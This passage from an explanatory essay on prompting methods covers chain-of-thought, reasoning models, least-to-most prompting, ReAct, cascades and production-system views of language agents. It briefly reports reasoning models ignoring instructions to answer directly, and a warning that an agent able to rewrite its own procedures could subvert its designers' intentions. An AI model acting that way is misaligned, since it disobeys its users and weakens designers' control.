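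Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't always make answers more reliable. The share of questions answered correctly on all 25 attempts rose by 10.1 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meincke and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with hard questions but introduces occasional mistakes on easy ones.

For reasoning models, the request raised scores by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 3.3. It also made responses take 20 to 80% longer. Asking a reasoning model to reason is therefore rarely worthwhile, but these results don't measure the value of its built-in reasoning, which stays on even when the model is told to answer directly.

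Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight models without built-in reasoning, the five techniques that ask for reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points compared with asking for only the answer letter. These five included "Let me think step by step," a request to plan first, and a version with an expert role. The differences among the five were not statistically significant. On four models with built-in reasoning, none of the five changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points.

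Switching on built-in reasoning could have a much larger effect. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 68.1% to 70.2%. Preet and colleagues checked that neither model produced separate reasoning tokens with built-in reasoning off. They excluded GPT-5 from this comparison because it still reasoned on 18.2% of questions even when they requested no reasoning. But their check can't rule out reasoning in the visible response, which might account for some of the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude.

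Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, found an even sharper contrast on 39 olympiad-level math problems. At temperature 0, Grok-4.1 solved 9.0% of them with its reasoning mode off and 53.8% with it on, averaged over two prompts. With the mode on, adding "Solve this step by step." made no difference at temperature 0. With the phrase, the model solved two or three fewer problems at each moderate temperature and three more at temperature 1. Over all four temperatures, it succeeded in 85 of 156 attempts with the phrase and 87 without it.

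### Reasoning by default

Developers first made written reasoning common through the later stages of training. *To CoT or not to CoT?* notes that by 2024 this training had led models such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 to reason in writing by default when given a reasoning problem. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained specifically to use a chain of thought (Willison 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Users could not see most of this reasoning.

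DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. In outline, the model attempts a problem, and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more probable. InstructGPT's training also used rewards, but they came from human preferences between outputs. When a program can check the answer, nobody has to judge or write the steps. If longer reasoning leads to more correct answers, the model learns to write more of it. According to Salah and Muneer, R1 developed long chains of thought this way, and habits such as checking its own work.

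The result is a shorter production sequence. A trigger phrase T gives Q → Q T ⇝ Q T R A, while a reasoning model needs only

Q ⇝ Q R A

As with context distillation, training has moved the effect of the added text into the weights.

Some models, including Grok-4.1 and Qwen4-Max, still let users switch reasoning off. Ariel and colleagues, citing documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, report that those developers' current flagship models no longer allow this. To get a direct answer from such a model, an evaluator has to ask for one or write the start of the reply, and asking may not work. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that did not follow instructions to answer directly or resumed reasoning after receiving the correct answer. By contrast, some new "decision models" write no reasoning and only score a fixed set of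 options.

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers models such as o3 and o4-mini, tells users to "avoid chain-of-thought prompts" because the models already reason internally. It warns that such prompts may not improve performance and "can sometimes hinder" it. The experiments with reasoning models mostly support the claim that the prompts may not help. The evidence that they do harm is weaker, but the extra time they take is a reason to leave them out.

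For demonstrations, the same guide recommends, "Try zero shot first, then few shot if needed". It says that examples can help with more complex output requirements but should match the instructions closely. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* adds that its GPT models, as distinct from its reasoning models, benefit from more explicit instructions about how to do a task. That distinction has since become less clear, because OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists GPT-5.5 among the models that reason before responding. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to start with the smallest prompt that meets the product's requirements, then adjust settings such as reasoning effort by testing them on representative examples.

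## Chains of model calls and the limits of the production view

A model that reasons by default still works only from its weights and its prompt. If a question is about a recent document or a video, something has to put the relevant information into the prompt. The 2023 table by Sumers and colleagues includes three methods in which a tool or a model supplies the added text. In the table, O stands for an observation and C for a critique.

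| Method | Production sequence | Source of the added text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Q → Q O ⇝ Q O A | A search of a text collection, such as Wikipedia |
| Socratic Models | Q ⇝ Q O ⇝ Q O A | A model that describes images or video |
| Self-critique | Q ⇝ Q A ⇝ Q A C ⇝ Q A C A | The language model itself |

Retrieval-augmented generation finds a passage related to the question and adds it to the prompt. KATE similarly finds and adds solved questions. The plain arrow applies only if the same question always retrieves the same passage. This holds for a stored copy of Wikipedia but may not hold for the live site, which people can edit at any time.

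Socratic Models, a method from 2022, uses a vision-language model to describe a video in words. This model also samples its output, so its step has a wavy arrow. The language model receives only the description. If the description is "a van outside a bakery", no later step can recover the van's colour. Newer models avoid this loss by accepting images directly, though Sumers and colleagues note that combining the two jobs in one model makes the system harder to update.

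In self-critique, the model answers, criticizes its answer and answers again. The table leaves out the request for a critique, much as it left out the answer cue used by Kojima and colleagues. If D is this request, the middle step becomes Q A → Q A D ⇝ Q A D C.

A critique brings in no outside information, so its value depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right ones it spoils. Suppose 60% of a model's first answers are right and revision corrects 30% of the wrong ones. If revision spoils 10% of the right ones, accuracy rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. If it spoils 25% of them, accuracy falls to 57%, even though the production sequence is the same. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues thought only GPT-4 was beginning to evaluate its own work reliably.

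### Least-to-most prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting often fails on problems that are harder than the demonstrations. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed splitting such a problem into easier ones. (This is a different group from the developers of APE.) Their method works as follows:

1. A program puts demonstrations of splitting problems before the question, and the model writes a list of subproblems.
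2. The program starts a new prompt with demonstrations of solving subproblems, followed by the first subproblem. The model answers it.
3. The program adds the next subproblem after that answer, and the model answers again. This continues up to the last subproblem, which is the original question.

If D stands for the splitting demonstrations, E for the solving demonstrations and S for a single subproblem, the production sequence is

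Q → D Q ⇝ D Q S → E S ⇝ E S A₁ → E S A₁ Q ⇝ E S A₁ Q A

The question disappears from the string when the program starts the second prompt, then reappears two steps later. A rule that only rewrites the current string couldn't restore it, so the program has to store it somewhere else. Sumers and colleagues call such storage working memory, which they define as data that persists between calls and from which the program builds each prompt.

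One of the tests was to join the last letters of the words in a list. Here is how the method would handle an invented list of four words:

| Call | What the program adds | What the model writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The splitting demonstrations and "river, lamp, cloud, song" | "river, lamp"; "river, lamp, cloud"; "river, lamp, cloud, song" |
| 2 | The solving demonstrations and "river, lamp" | "r" and "p" make "rp" |
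| 3 | "river, lamp, cloud" | "rp" and "d" make "rpd" |
| 4 | "river, lamp, cloud, song" | "rpd" and "g" make "rpdg" |

The solving prompt had just two demonstrations, "think, machine" and "think, machine, learning", and the solution to the longer list started from the result for the shorter one. Zhou and colleagues tested 500 lists of each length with code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

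| Words in the list | Answers only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

Small errors still add up over many steps. A 12-word list requires adding a letter 11 times. If each addition succeeded independently with probability p, the 74% accuracy on these lists would mean p¹¹ = 0.74, so p = 0.973. The four-word lists give almost the same value, 0.980. Most of the errors were dropped or doubled letters, such as joining "dte" and "w" to make "dte".

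With chain-of-thought prompting, the model listed all the last letters and then joined them in one step. The methods therefore differ in the size of each step as well as the number of calls, so the gain may not require separate calls. Adding demonstrations didn't close the gap. With eight, chain-of-thought prompting reached only 38.4% on 12-word lists.

The largest difference was on SCAN, a test of turning commands into actions, in which "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. On the version that tests longer action sequences than those in the training set, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. Both methods used the same 14 demonstrations of translating commands, so those alone can't explain the difference. Least-to-most prompting had 8 more that showed how to split a command. But Zhou and colleagues had chosen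 the 14 to cover everything SCAN commands can mean, which is impossible for most tasks. A separate script expanded expressions such as "LOOK" * 2 in the model's output.

Least-to-most prompting helped much less on GSM8K, where it scored 62.4% compared with 60.9% for chain-of-thought prompting. The gain was larger on problems with at least five steps, at 45.2% compared with 39.1%, but least-to-most prompting did slightly worse on two-step problems. The model split and solved each problem in a single call, so this test didn't measure the effect of chaining calls. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the problems it had failed if a person split them correctly, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right subproblems. Their demonstrations of splitting math problems also didn't help with commonsense questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

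### ReAct and the outside world

In least-to-most prompting, the model's first completion determines the remaining subproblems. In ReAct, each step can also depend on something outside the model. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate between reasoning and actions, such as searching Wikipedia. After each action, a program adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. If D stands for the demonstrations, R for reasoning and M for an action (a "move"), the sequence begins

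Q → D Q ⇝ D Q R₁ M₁ → D Q R₁ M₁ O₁ ⇝ D Q R₁ M₁ O₁ R₂ M₂ → …

For factual questions, the model could use three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of the requested Wikipedia page, or similar page names if that page didn't exist. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string. "Finish" gave the answer and ended the loop.

No one can write out the whole sequence in advance, because the second search may depend on what the first one found. The arrow before O₁ also differs from the earlier plain arrows. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where the result of an action such as "take paper 2" depends on where things are in the house, information that isn't in the prompt. The step therefore resembles turning on the furnace in Newell and Simon's thermostat example more than replacing one string with another.

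The next table shows results for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a fact-checking test. The vote is self-consistency with 21 chains.

| Method | HotpotQA (% correct) | FEVER (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought with a vote | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without reasoning | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
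| ReAct, then a vote if it finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| A vote, then ReAct if no answer gets half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct, which let the model search Wikipedia, beat chain-of-thought prompting on FEVER but not on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA solutions and attributed 56% of the chain-of-thought failures, but none of the ReAct failures, to made-up facts or reasoning. However, 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that found nothing useful, and 47% came from reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions. Combining the two methods gave the best prompting results, but specialized systems trained for these tests scored higher, with 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

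ReAct succeeded in 71% of 134 ALFWorld games with the best of six prompts and in 57% on average. The best prompt with actions alone reached 45%, and a system trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of task reached 37%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for such results, attributing ReAct's performance to the close similarity between the demonstrations and the test problems. It reports that even using synonyms in the demonstrations could affect performance.

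Yao and colleagues did write separate ALFWorld demonstrations for each type of task. But the similarity between demonstrations and tasks can't fully explain their result, because their action-only prompts used the same games as demonstrations. The criticism is about whether the written reasoning helps. Either way, a model would need the loop of acting and observing, since it can't know what is in a drawer before opening it.

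### Prompting methods as probabilistic programs

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, described the same kinds of methods in another way a year before Sumers and colleagues. They treat a prompting method as a probabilistic program, which draws some of its values at random. In a cascade, these values are strings, and a language model gives their probabilities. Chain-of-thought prompting looks like this in the two notations, with D for the demonstrations:

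```
Productions:   Q → D Q ⇝ D Q R A

Cascade:       draw R from P(R | D, Q)
               draw A from P(A | D, Q, R)
```

The production sequence shows the exact string that the model receives, including the order of its parts. The cascade omits this order and shows only which strings each draw depends on, since the order of terms after the bar in a conditional probability has no meaning. The omission matters because the order of demonstrations can greatly affect a model's answers.

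The advantage of the cascade is that it supports calculations. Adding up the probability of an answer over all chains gives the quantity that self-consistency estimates. The cascade can also work backwards from an answer to the reasoning that probably led to it. Suppose that a model answers the question about Tom's apples with one of two chains:

| Chain | Probability of the chain | Probability that it ends in 12 | Product |
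| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplies 3 by 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Adds 3 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The model answers 12 with probability 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41. Given that the answer is 12, the probability that the model multiplied is 0.38 / 0.41, or about 0.93. A program can approximate this by drawing many chains and discarding those that don't end in 12, which is called rejection sampling. The production arrows can't express this calculation because they run only forwards.

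The Self-Taught Reasoner, a training method from 2022, uses the backward calculation to produce written reasoning for questions that come with only answers. It samples chains until one reaches the known answer, then fine-tunes the model on the chains that succeeded. Dohan and colleagues also express verifiers this way, by conditioning on the verifier's judgment that the reasoning is valid.

Cascades are harder to use than to write down. No one can add up probabilities over all possible strings, and the most advanced method Dohan and colleagues tested was rejection sampling. In their experiment, two copies of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA played Twenty Questions, and one tried to guess a concept known to the other. They ran 50 conversations for each concept, and the model solved 29% of the tasks. They didn't compare this with a version written without cascades, so the result shows only that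 the program worked.

### Rewriting taken literally

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that a language model can be a production system in the strict sense. They used Lag systems, which resemble the two-rule system that Post studied in 1921. A Lag system reads a fixed number of symbols at the front of a string, adds new symbols at the end and deletes the first one. Here is an invented system that reads two symbols at a time:

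```
Rules:   aa → b     ab → a     ba → b     bb → a

Start    aab
aa → b   abb
ab → a   bba
bb → a   baa
```

If a model always gives the same output for the same context, a Lag system can reproduce its behaviour with one rule for each possible context. But the list of rules would be far too long to use in practice, since GPT-2 would need about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ rules just to cover full context windows.

Schuurmans and colleagues also constructed a Lag system with 2,027 rules that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation when given a suitable input. They put all the rules in a prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In each call, the model received this prompt and the next two symbols of the string being processed. The model gave the right output in all 2,027 cases, and they concluded that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer.

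The conclusion depends on running the model in an unusual way. The temperature is zero and the random seeds are fixed. A program slides a two-symbol window along a string of unlimited length and appends each output to the end of the string, whereas a model normally continues directly from the text it has just read. For 16 of the rules, the model must write two symbols instead of one. Without these two-symbol outputs, the string could never grow and the system would no longer be universal.

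The simulation is also extremely slow. Each step is a call to the model. For a string of n symbols, moving the Turing machine's reading position one place left takes 2n steps, while moving it one place right usually takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a single transformer and proved that, for every function a computer can compute, some prompt makes the transformer compute it for any input. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that suitable weights exist for each problem, whereas here the weights stay the same and only the prompt changes.

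The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s, written in instructions such as "write 1 on tape A" or "move left on tape B". The transformer records each instruction in its chain of thought as it carries it out, so it can reconstruct what is on the tapes. If an ordinary Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs at most about t log t.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, an idealized form of attention, greedy decoding and no limit on the number of written steps. No one trained this transformer, and its vocabulary of 23 tokens has no words. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a request in English can make a trained model compute any given function.

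Neither result explains why "Let's think step by step" improves an answer. In both, the prompt gives the exact procedure, and the model only has to follow it without error. Ordinary users rely on the model to find the procedure, and it can make mistakes along the way. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being correct, a 1,000-step computation would finish without error only 37% of the time.

### What the production view predicts

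A classical production has a condition that people can read and an effect they can know in advance. The code around a chain of model calls still contains such rules. "If no answer gets half the votes, run ReAct" is as clear as any rule in the thermostat. A call to the model has neither property, because any text will trigger a completion and people can't tell from the text what the completion will be.

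The production sequence doesn't show which added phrase works better. "Let's think step by step." and "It's a beautiful day." both give Q → Q T ⇝ Q T R U A in shortened form, where T is the added phrase and U is the answer cue, but only the first made text-davinci-002 much more accurate on MultiArith. The notation also doesn't show that the better phrase will do little for a reasoning model. Both findings came from experiments.

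The view does imply that a model's output depends only on the string it receives. The probabilities for the next token are the same whether a person or a model wrote the reasoning in that string. Lanham and colleagues relied on this when they inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. The view also implies that a later call can't use anything the program has removed from the prompt. But both claims follow from defining a language model as P(Y | X), so they don't require the comparison to Post or Markov. They also apply to the full string, which may include text that users don't see, such as o1's hidden reasoning.

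The production view is therefore more useful for organizing known methods than for predicting which will work. It shows that KATE and retrieval-augmented generation differ mainly in the kind of text they retrieve. It also reveals steps that a method's usual description leaves out, such as the second call in zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

### The case for using it to design agents

Sumers and colleagues wanted the comparison to help people build language agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose actions. Researchers had spent decades developing ways to control large production systems. If language models resemble such systems, the same methods might work for them.

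Their main example is Soar, a program design modelled on human thought. Soar keeps its productions in long-term memory. In each cycle, some productions propose and rank actions, Soar chooses the best one, and other productions carry it out. Most language agents in 2023 generated one action and took it. ReAct does this after reasoning. Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, comes closer to Soar because it proposes several partial solutions, evaluates them and can return to an earlier one.

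In the framework that Sumers and colleagues derived from this comparison, a designer specifies an agent's memory, its possible actions and its procedure for choosing among them. For a shopping assistant, they suggest one memory for the items on sale and another for each customer's past purchases. The assistant could add to the record of purchases but not change the inventory or its own code. They warn that letting an agent rewrite its own procedures could introduce bugs or allow it to subvert its designers' intentions.

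They also recommend dividing the work between code and the model. Code is readable but handles only situations its designer foresaw, while a model is hard to interpret but more flexible. They would therefore use code sparingly, for general procedures that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as a search through alternative plans.

This is sensible advice, but the paper supports it only by describing existing agents, and doesn't test whether designers who use the framework build better ones. Least-to-most prompting and ReAct both appeared before the paper, so inventing them didn't require the production view. The framework's more distinctive contribution was to show what agents lacked. For instance, Sumers and colleagues knew of no recent language agent that learned better ways to retrieve information from its memory.

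Later work has kept much of the structure but has not settled on one formalism. Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, still found no unifying theory for studies of people working with AI agents, and proposed a framework based on Petri nets, which are diagrams of how events change a system's state. ReAct's loop also remains in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the loop as making the reasoning behind an answer visible at each step, although the experiments on faithfulness give reason to doubt that the visible reasoning is complete.

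Sumers and colleagues themselves asked whether stronger models would make such frameworks unnecessary. A future model might list its options, evaluate them and keep its whole memory within a very long context, or do all this without writing anything down. Reasoning models have since taken over some of the steps that used to require separate calls, but they still need a program to run a search or open a file and return the result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness and defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and tracks the state between calls.
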